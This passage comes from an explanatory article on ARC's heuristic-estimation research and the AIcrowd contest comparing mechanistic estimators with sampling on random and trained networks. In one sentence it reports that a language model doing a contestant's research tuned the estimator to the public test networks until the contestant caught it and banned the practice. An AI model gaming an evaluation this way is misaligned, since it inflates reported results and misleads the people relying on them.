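Above a tenth of the budget, doubling the samples halves the MSE and doubles the multiplier, so the score stays the same. Below that, the multiplier stays at 0.1, so using fewer samples raises the MSE and makes the score worse. A sampler should therefore use at least about 6,500 samples. jamesrahenry credits this observation to the contestant amalgonim.

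If the estimator also has a bias $b$ that more samples do not reduce, the score becomes

$$\left(b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\frac{cN}{B} = \frac{\sigma^2 c}{B} + b^2\,\frac{cN}{B}.$$

The second term grows with $N$ because extra compute raises the multiplier without changing the bias. Using exactly a tenth of the budget is best and gives a score of $\sigma^2c/B + 0.1\,b^2$. A deterministic estimator that needs less than a tenth of the budget scores $0.1\,b^2$.

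The same reasoning applies to samplers whose error does not fall as $1/N$. If the MSE falls as $N^{-p}$, the score changes as $N^{1-p}$, so it is best to use the whole budget when $p$ is above 1 and a tenth of it when $p$ is below 1. The contestant skye_nygaard measured an exponent of 1.21 to 1.24 for a fixed set of inputs and therefore kept the full set. Another contestant, omer_kiraz, found that doubling a regular lattice from 20,000 to 40,000 points lowered the MSE by 42% but raised the score by 15%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8.

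### The organisers' baselines and plain sampling

When an estimator uses more than a tenth of the budget, dividing plain sampling's score by the estimator's score gives exactly its advantage over sampling at matched compute. Estimators that use less are scored as if they had used a tenth of the budget, so they have to be as accurate as about 6,500 samples to beat sampling, however little compute they use.

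WhestBench gives the errors of the organisers' baselines on 100 networks of width 256 and depth 8. It does not list plain sampling, but we can work out its error using the variance of one pass, which is about 0.18, and the compute per sample. AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* says one sample takes about a million FLOPs.

| Method | Raw MSE | Compute, in forward passes | As accurate as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
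| Always zero | 0.83 | 0 | 0.2 samples | $8.3 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| Mean propagation | $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.6 | 240 samples | $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Covariance propagation | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 385 | 4,900 samples | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Plain sampling, a tenth of the budget | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6,500 | 6,500 samples | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |

At matched compute, mean propagation beats sampling by a factor of about 90 and covariance propagation by about 13. Both still score worse than plain sampling. The contest asks for the most accurate answer at a generous budget, and an estimator that stops after 385 passes' worth of work gets little credit for its thrift. (AIcrowd's challenge page also carries an older version of the rules, with a minimum multiplier of 0.5, which would have been even harder on cheap methods.)

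Repeating the calculation for the other rounds shows how much the shape of the network matters.

| Round | Score of plain sampling | Score of covariance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, depth 8 | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Width 256, depth 32 | $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Width 1,024, depth 16 | about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

From the warm-up to Phase 1, the networks became four times deeper, and covariance propagation went from slightly worse than sampling to 13 times worse. Extra depth lowers the variance of one pass and raises the error of covariance propagation. The prediction for sampling in Phase 1 is reliable, because the grader's own reference sampler scored $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$, within 4% of the calculated value.

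### Phase 1: better samplers

The best entries in the warm-up round appeared to be variants of ARC's factorised third-order algorithm, combined with small learned networks that took the estimated cumulants as inputs. AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". ARC's expectation did not hold at this shape, at least for the methods contestants found in about two months.

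The table lists some of the public scores, most of them from jamesrahenry's survey. The last column shows the score of the grader's reference sampler divided by each method's score.

| Method | Raw MSE | Score | Lead over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, method unpublished | $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 35 |
| Fixed directions, analytic correction at layer 9 | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7.1 |
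| Fixed directions, inactive neurons removed | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 6.7 |
| Fixed directions, fast matrix products | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.2 |
| Lattice of 20,000 points | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.9 |
| Mechanistic, compressed fourth-order terms | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.39 |
| Mechanistic, learned from 500,000 networks | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.95 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.33 |
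| Covariance propagation | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.08 |

The published leaders replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions. skye_nygaard's *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* (2026) explains why this works. A ReLU network without biases has the property that doubling the input doubles the output. The length and the direction of a Gaussian input are independent, so if $R$ is the length and $U$ is the direction,

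$$\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(U)].$$

The average length has a known formula, which leaves only an average over directions, or points on the surface of a sphere in 256 dimensions. Removing the random length reduces the variance only slightly, by about 5% for one pass in the Phase 1 networks. Most of the gain comes from choosing the directions well.

The popular choice has 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any polynomial of degree 5 or less has exactly the same average over these directions as over the whole sphere. The opposite pairs alone cancel every odd-degree term. Most of the sets come from the Kerdock code, an error-correcting code. jamesrahenry counted four teams that built the complete set of directions.

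Any two directions from different sets meet at the same angle, up to sign, and this matters more to the method's success than the exactness for polynomials. The contestant ely2sh proved that, for very wide networks, this arrangement has the smallest average error of any equally weighted collection of such sets. ely2sh also noticed that a common version of the construction lacked one of the 129 sets, which breaks the exactness at degree 4, and found that adding the missing set improved the MSE by only about 0.9%.

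A better fixed set of directions would improve accuracy very little. skye_nygaard and another contestant, kaileh57, each report a computer-assisted proof that no fixed set of 66,048 directions with positive weights can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.023%. The proofs apply to the infinite-width limit, and skye_nygaard warns that their own proof has not been independently verified. The proofs don't cover methods that choose the directions after looking at the network.

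Contestants therefore tried to reduce the compute used per direction. skye_nygaard kept the 66,048 directions and changed only the matrix multiplication method, using a recursive one that needs 16,807 block products instead of the usual 32,768. The raw MSE stayed the same to three significant figures, the share of the budget used fell from 99% to 64%, and the score improved by a factor of 1.54. A factor of roughly 2.5 in the total 4.2-fold lead over plain sampling comes from the directions, and the rest comes from the reduced arithmetic.

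Another way to save compute is to use the weights directly. If a neuron's mean input is more than three standard deviations below zero, its output is almost always zero, so the program can drop it. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the ReLU almost never changes the input, so the program can treat the neuron as linear. Only the neurons in between need the full calculation. A team called SOX introduced this sorting, estimating the means and variances with an analytic pass that takes little compute, and others adopted it. Dropping too many neurons can quickly cancel the savings. When ely2sh used 1,024 trial inputs to decide which neurons to drop, dropping those that fired on fewer than 16 of the inputs doubled the MSE.

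### Combining samples with formulas

Several of the best entries also used analytic estimates to correct the samples. The standard technique is a *control variate*. Suppose a sampler estimates the average output as $S$, and the same samples give an average $H$ for some quantity inside the network whose true average $\mu$ is known. The difference $H - \mu$ shows how unrepresentative the samples happen to be. If errors in $H$ tend to come with errors in $S$, one can subtract the predicted part:

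$$S - \beta\,(H - \mu).$$

With the best $\beta$, the variance falls by a factor of $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $S$ and $H$.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ for a hybrid of this kind. According to jamesrahenry's summary, the team compares the average activations at layer 9 with an analytic estimate of them. It then fits a linear map that predicts how a discrepancy at layer 9 affects the output, and subtracts three quarters of the predicted error. This correction lowered the final MSE by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%) and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

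Choosing the layer involves a trade-off, because activations near the output are more strongly correlated with it, but analytic estimates get worse with depth, and an error in $\mu$ biases the answer. The contestant mliston found that with nearly exact values of $\mu$, a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the MSE and deeper layers were always better, while with values from a simple formula, deeper layers were always worse. hyojun_kwon got a 2.39-fold reduction from a correction at layer 6, and estimated that a perfect one at the second-to-last layer would give a 110-fold reduction. Much better analytic estimates could therefore improve the samplers.

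The opposite arrangement, with sampling for most of the network and a formula for the final step, did less well. The entry mentioned earlier that used quasi-random inputs for 31 layers and a formula for the last one scored $4.98 \times 10^{-7}$, only slightly better than plain sampling. In jamesrahenry's sampler, replacing the last average with a formula made the MSE 1.35 times worse.

### Why the analytic methods lost at depth 32

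The clearest measurement of bias and variance comes from the contestant violeta, who ran a sampler with $N =$ 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 samples on the same networks. The MSE fell from $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7.1 \times 10^{-7}$. violeta fitted it with $F + aN^{-\alpha}$, where $F$ is a floor that sampling cannot remove, and found $\alpha = 1.04$ with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.24. The floor was below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and consistent with zero. Two versions whose compute differed by a factor of 3.7 scored $2.75 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.74 \times 10^{-7}$, nearly equal, as the derivation above predicts.

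violeta's analytic attempts had no variance but far too much bias. The best of them at depth 32 had an MSE of $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which cannot score better than $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$, about seven times worse than plain sampling. Adding fourth-order cumulants improved the error by a factor of only 1.004.

These figures are self-reported. The AI model Claude wrote the half of the write-up that contains them, and language models did almost all of the research. The fit estimates three free parameters from only four data points, and the interval for $\alpha$ is wide. violeta also caught one model tuning the estimator to the public test networks, and banned the practice. The result is still plausible because independent work supports it.

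Team Puffi's mechanistic entry, for example, keeps ARC's third-order method and adds a compressed form of the fourth-order cumulants, with a few constants fitted on 160 networks. In the team's tests on 30 new networks, its MSE was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, using a small fraction of the fourth-order method's compute. But its error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions, and the entry scored 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. Another contestant, keenanpepper, trained a sampling-free estimator on half a million random networks and also lost to plain sampling. One elaborate component used 61% of the estimator's compute, but deleting it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

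Two experiments suggest that nearly all of covariance propagation's error at depth 32 builds up as the estimator carries slightly wrong means and covariances from layer to layer, and that the Gaussian assumption at the last ReLU contributes very little. The contestant trim_qewas replaced the approximate means and covariances at every layer with their true values, obtained from very large samples. Under the contest's rules, covariance propagation would then score about $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$, good enough for roughly fifth place. keenanpepper did a similar test and got a raw MSE of $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$, or a score of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Both scores are slightly better than the best score with a published method, and at least a hundred times better than covariance propagation with its own estimates.

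The contest's scoring rule also made the loss look larger. *predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, compared an analytic baseline with plain sampling at matched compute ($2n$ samples for a network of width $n$). At width 256 and depth 32, the two had almost the same median error (ratio 1.04, interval 0.75 to 1.38). The depth at which sampling becomes more accurate rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. Measured by FLOPs alone, Phase 1 was close to a tie between simple versions of the two approaches. Sampling scored 13 times better because it could keep improving until it had used a tenth of the budget, while covariance propagation finished before that point.

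### The top of the public ranking

The best score in Phase 1, $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ by the contestant ednacob, has no published explanation. Its raw MSE is about five times lower than that of the fixed directions, a larger improvement than the proofs show is possible for any fixed set of that size. The entry used about half the budget. The program may weight the directions differently for each network. andrei_bulzan found that averaging the 129 sets of directions with weights chosen using the true answer could reduce the error about 5.5-fold. Weights based on information a contestant could legitimately use removed only about 1% of the error. jamesrahenry notes that the 5.5-fold reduction nearly matches the entry's fivefold improvement, which is suggestive but far from evidence of how the entry works.

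Two other entries had reported scores of $9.5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, far beyond what published techniques could explain. Both dropped out of the ranking in the final public rescoring, and one of their authors reappeared with an ordinary score. Most of the other high-ranking contestants have published nothing either. The score prizes give them no reason to, so the write-ups show only part of what contestants know.

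The public scores may also overstate every contestant's performance. keenanpepper found that the 50 networks behind the ranking were unusually easy. Fewer than 0.2% of random draws of 50 networks from the public collection had an average error as low. Some contestants made hundreds of submissions, which gave them many chances to adapt to these networks. The rerun on new networks should remove that advantage.

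### A wider network for Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, which largely determines the error of covariance propagation, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. AIcrowd still expects depth to be a challenge at 16 layers.

A member of Team Puffi had suggested a different remedy in the discussion of andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, which was to reduce the budget until sampling required too much compute. Plain sampling scores $\sigma^2c/B$, so a budget ten times smaller would make its score ten times worse, about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ in Phase 1. Covariance propagation would still score $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$, because it would still use less than a tenth of the budget. The two scores would be close, although the improved samplers would probably still lead.

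The wider network changed the order of the baselines. Covariance propagation now scores $4.05 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ for plain sampling, and uses only 2.4% of the budget, so an entry can do extra computation without a score penalty. The blend described earlier, in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, uses the spare compute to draw about 4,000 samples. Its 25% improvement was measured against covariance propagation. The errors of its two parts were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, and the best weight in hindsight was 0.734, close to the 0.75 that the entry used. It scored $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$ on the contest server.

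With ordinary matrix multiplication, 504aldo's third-order estimator used about 37% of the Phase 2 budget, which corresponds to a score of about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, nearly 40 times better than the blend. No published sampler in Phase 1 beat plain sampling by more than a factor of about 7, while this estimator beat it by a factor of about 140. So a mechanistic method has the strongest documented result so far on the wider network, as ARC originally expected.

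The final ranking is not yet decided. Submissions close on 17 October, and contestants then have another week to send in their technical reports. According to a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum, the winners will be announced on 15 November. When AIcrowd launched Phase 2, it was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on new networks and had not decided the Phase 1 prizes. As of early October, the Phase 1 winners do not appear to have been publicly announced.

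## The same test on other problems and on trained networks

ARC has also tried to match sampling on random problems other than MLPs and on trained networks. It has mostly succeeded on the random problems. Among trained networks, it reports matching sampling only on those with 32 parameters or fewer.

### Intersections of random half-spaces

A half-space consists of all points $x$ with $v \cdot x \ge 0$ for some vector $v$. In ARC's first test problem, $k$ random unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in $n$ dimensions define $k$ half-spaces, and the goal is to estimate the fraction of directions $x$ that lie in all of them. This is also the probability that $k$ ReLU neurons in a single layer are all active. Sampling draws $1/\varepsilon^2$ random directions and checks $k$ dot products for each, which takes time of order $kn/\varepsilon^2$.

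ARC approximates the function that is 1 inside the intersection and 0 outside it with a polynomial in the coordinates of $x$, adding one vector at a time:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the function that is 1 if $v_t \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.
3. The product is no longer a polynomial. Replace it with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that has the smallest mean squared difference from it over random directions.
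4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next vector. After the last one, return the exact average of the polynomial.

The degree $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d$ is at most the sampling budget, $1/\varepsilon^2$. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has about $n^d/d!$ coefficients, so the algorithm stores roughly as many numbers as there are samples, or fewer. In 100 dimensions with a budget of 10,000 samples, $d$ is 2 and the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients.

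With two vectors we can do the calculation by hand. Let $x$ be Gaussian, which leaves the answer unchanged because only the direction of $x$ matters, and let $\rho = v_1 \cdot v_2$. The best polynomial of degree 2 for the first half-space is $\tfrac12 + v_1 \cdot x/\sqrt{2\pi}$, whose quadratic part happens to be zero. Multiplying by the second half-space's function and averaging gives

$$\frac14 + \frac{\rho}{2\pi}, \qquad\text{while the exact answer is}\qquad \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

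In 100 dimensions, $\rho$ is typically about 0.1, which gives an error of $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with a typical error of 0.0044 from 10,000 samples. With more vectors, step 3 discards a little more each time.

Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow. ARC sped this up by using Hermite polynomials, and the whole algorithm now takes time of order $k(\log 1/\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is faster than sampling unless $1/\varepsilon$ exceeds about $2^{\sqrt n}$. ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice.

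### Other random products

The function that the polynomial approximates is a product of $k$ factors, one for each random vector. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same approach to other random products. In random 3-SAT, each factor is a clause, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_5$ or $x_8$", and the task is to estimate how many settings of the variables satisfy all the clauses. The paper also covers the permanent of a random $n \times n$ matrix. Each way of picking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of $n$ entries, and the permanent is the sum of all $n!$ products.

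The main design choice is which information to keep after each multiplication. Let $g$ be the product of the factors so far and $f$ the product of the remaining ones. The goal is to estimate the average of $fg$. The estimator has not yet processed $f$, but the distribution of $f$ is known, so it can keep the parts of $g$ that a random $f$ overlaps with most strongly and discard the rest. ARC finds these parts by diagonalising the average of $ff^\top$, treating functions as long vectors. The largest eigenvalue among the discarded parts then limits the mean squared error. For half-spaces, the procedure keeps the low-degree polynomials.

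On half-spaces and random 3-SAT, ARC roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It is further behind on permanents of matrices with random entries of 0 and 1. Permanents with random entries of $-1$ and $1$ are trivial because the products are uncorrelated. The average of the $n!$ products has a mean square of $1/n!$, so for a $10 \times 10$ matrix, always answering zero is as accurate as 3.6 million samples. An estimator with more time can compute some of the products and count the rest as zero. With entries of 0 and 1, products that share entries are positively correlated, which an estimator has to account for.

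ARC has a second algorithm for 3-SAT, which simulates random walks. A more general form allows each factor's coefficients to have any size as long as their signs are random, so the problems need not be fully random. ARC still has no general solution for half-spaces whose vectors come from a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix, or for those chosen by a learning algorithm. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder than random MLPs.

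### Why training breaks low-order truncation

Cumulant propagation can drop high-order cumulants because they are small in a wide random network, where many terms with random signs nearly cancel. Training by gradient descent does not produce random signs, so these terms may not cancel in a trained network.

Suppose a network has a very wide hidden layer and one output neuron with a ReLU, and training has made that neuron compute $f = z^2 - 1$ before its ReLU, where $z$ is the component of the input along some fixed direction. Then $f$ has mean 0 and variance 2. An estimator that knows both exactly and treats $f$ as Gaussian estimates the average after the ReLU as $\sqrt2 \times 0.399 \approx 0.564$. The true average is $2\varphi(1) \approx 0.484$. Monte Carlo sampling has the same error with about 210 samples, and making the network wider doesn't reduce the estimator's error. The third and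 fourth cumulants of $f$ are 8 and 48, whereas in a random network of width $n$ both would be of order $1/n$. The third has no effect on the estimate, because its coefficient in the ReLU formula is zero when the mean is zero. Adding the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.282, which is further from the true average.

If $f$ had the same variance but spread it evenly over $r$ perpendicular directions, its third and fourth cumulants would be $8/\sqrt r$ and $48/r$. Truncation would then work well for large $r$, but it fails here because training has concentrated the output on a single direction.

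The explanation in the matching sampling principle, which ARC also calls "advice", would give the estimator information about such structure. ARC suspects that the advice should specify which higher-order deviations from a Gaussian to track, and that an algorithm should update the advice with each gradient step. In the example, the advice could consist of the direction $u$ and the fact that $f$ is a quadratic function of the input's component along $u$. The estimator would then need to calculate only a one-dimensional integral.

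### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights used networks of this shape, with a very wide, random first layer and an arbitrary second layer $v$. For every $v$, the estimator must match sampling on average over the random first layer. A further task is to compute the advice from a complete record of the training run that produced $v$, in time proportional to the run's length.

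ARC's plan is to find the cumulants of $f$, the input to the final activation function, and calculate the average output from them. It approximates $f$ with a polynomial in the inputs and stores the coefficients of each degree in a table. For a quadratic $f = x^\top A x - \mathrm{tr}(A)$, the only table is the matrix $A$, and the $m$-th cumulant is

$$\kappa_m = 2^{m-1}(m-1)!\;\mathrm{tr}(A^m).$$

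This multiplies $m$ copies of the table together in a ring. In the example above, $A$ is $uu^\top$ and every trace is 1, so the cumulants keep growing with $m$. Higher-degree polynomials allow infinitely many ways to link the tables, and the estimator has to add up the results.

The plan leaves two problems. The first is obtaining the tables. ARC's solution is to include them in the advice, which has room for them as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The second problem is approximating the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is enough time to do this by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC was still looking in 2025 for ways to recognise early which terms are negligible. The 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues still lists trained MLPs as an open problem.

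ARC can't predict how a finished algorithm would compare with sampling in practice. The algorithm would probably be complicated, which could make it slow, but it would match sampling in the worst case and so might do better on typical networks. The setting is narrow, since training normally changes every layer.

### Training a network on the estimate

Heuristic estimators can also be compared with sampling by training a network with each and checking whether the estimator's result is as good. Cumulant propagation gives a differentiable estimate of the loss, so gradient descent can minimise that estimate directly. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers.

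The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs $A$ and $B$ of the two networks, which depends only on means and covariances:

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Wu and colleagues therefore stacked the two networks side by side as one network, set the initial covariance matrix to reflect that both halves receive the same input, and ran covariance propagation. They compared this with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss by sampling. Stochastic gradient descent used 36 inputs per step so that each step took a comparable number of FLOPs. Both methods ran for 256 steps, with learning rates tuned to within a factor of 2.

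Training on the heuristic estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent. Both students ended with a loss below 0.23, the average variance of an output, so they had learned more than the teacher's average output. Wu and colleagues suggest that their estimator did worse because its guarantees hold only for random weights, and the student's weights are random only at the start of training. The estimate's bias may also have contributed. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it used much smaller networks than those on which cumulant propagation does best.

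### AlgZoo

In AlgZoo, ARC's collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the estimator has to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a sequence of random Gaussian numbers and output the position of the second largest. Each network keeps a short list of hidden values and updates it after each number.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
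|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much better |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not competitive |

An estimate for one network could be accurate by luck, so ARC adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly and averages the squared error over many noisy copies. Retraining the network with many random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute.

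For the 10-parameter network, ARC went through the linear regions one by one. This method scales badly because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Neither approach is practical for the 432-parameter network. Each run of that network takes about 2,900 multiply-adds. Sampling 10,000 runs estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points with under 30 million multiply-adds, which is a demanding standard to beat.

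ARC understands part of this network. One hidden neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if they were all negative. Others depend on the maximum of all the numbers except one. These leave-one-out maxima help with the task because omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy with 22 hidden neurons. The trained network has 16, and most of the ones ARC hasn't explained are densely connected to the rest. ARC also hasn't tracked how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. It cannot turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of how often the network is right, and it has published the problem as an open challenge.

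### Inputs without a formula

Practical networks also differ from these examples because their inputs come from real data, whose distribution is unknown. One of ARC's ideas is to learn the distribution from samples but analyse the network mechanistically. ARC's simplest example has a single Gaussian input with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses $T$ samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from a formula.

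The mean squared error (MSE) still falls as $1/T$, but with a smaller constant. For a ReLU, when the true mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the MSE is about $0.25/T$, compared with $0.34/T$ for averaging the ReLU's output over all the samples. For a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3, the MSE is about 70 times smaller than that of sampling. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem, and real data would need a far more complicated model than one Gaussian.

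### Initialisation as the base case

Success on random networks may not carry over to trained ones, mainly because random networks have no structure to explain, and explaining structure is the hardest part of the matching sampling principle. The error bounds for random MLPs also depend on cancellations that training can destroy. In 2026, an ARC researcher writing about how to identify structure and give it to an estimator conceded that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He added that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

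ARC replies that every network starts out random, and compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case. The inductive step is an algorithm that updates the advice after each gradient step, and should keep it good enough if it was good enough before. The analogy explains why ARC had to solve random networks first, but it is not evidence that an inductive step exists.

One proposal for the inductive step relies on compression. If a network's weights have structure that causes errors in an estimator designed for random weights, understanding that structure should allow a shorter description of the weights. The advice would be this shorter description, which the estimator would treat as random. Equivalently, the advice could specify a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. ARC no longer thinks this works quite as stated,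 because a network might begin by computing a function of its weights that is hard to invert, and the estimator might then need a short description of the function's output instead.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network. He takes some encouragement from mathematicians, who have usually managed to explain the patterns they found, but gives this second bet less than a 50% chance of being right. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include efficiently finding explanations for trained networks, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks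 ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
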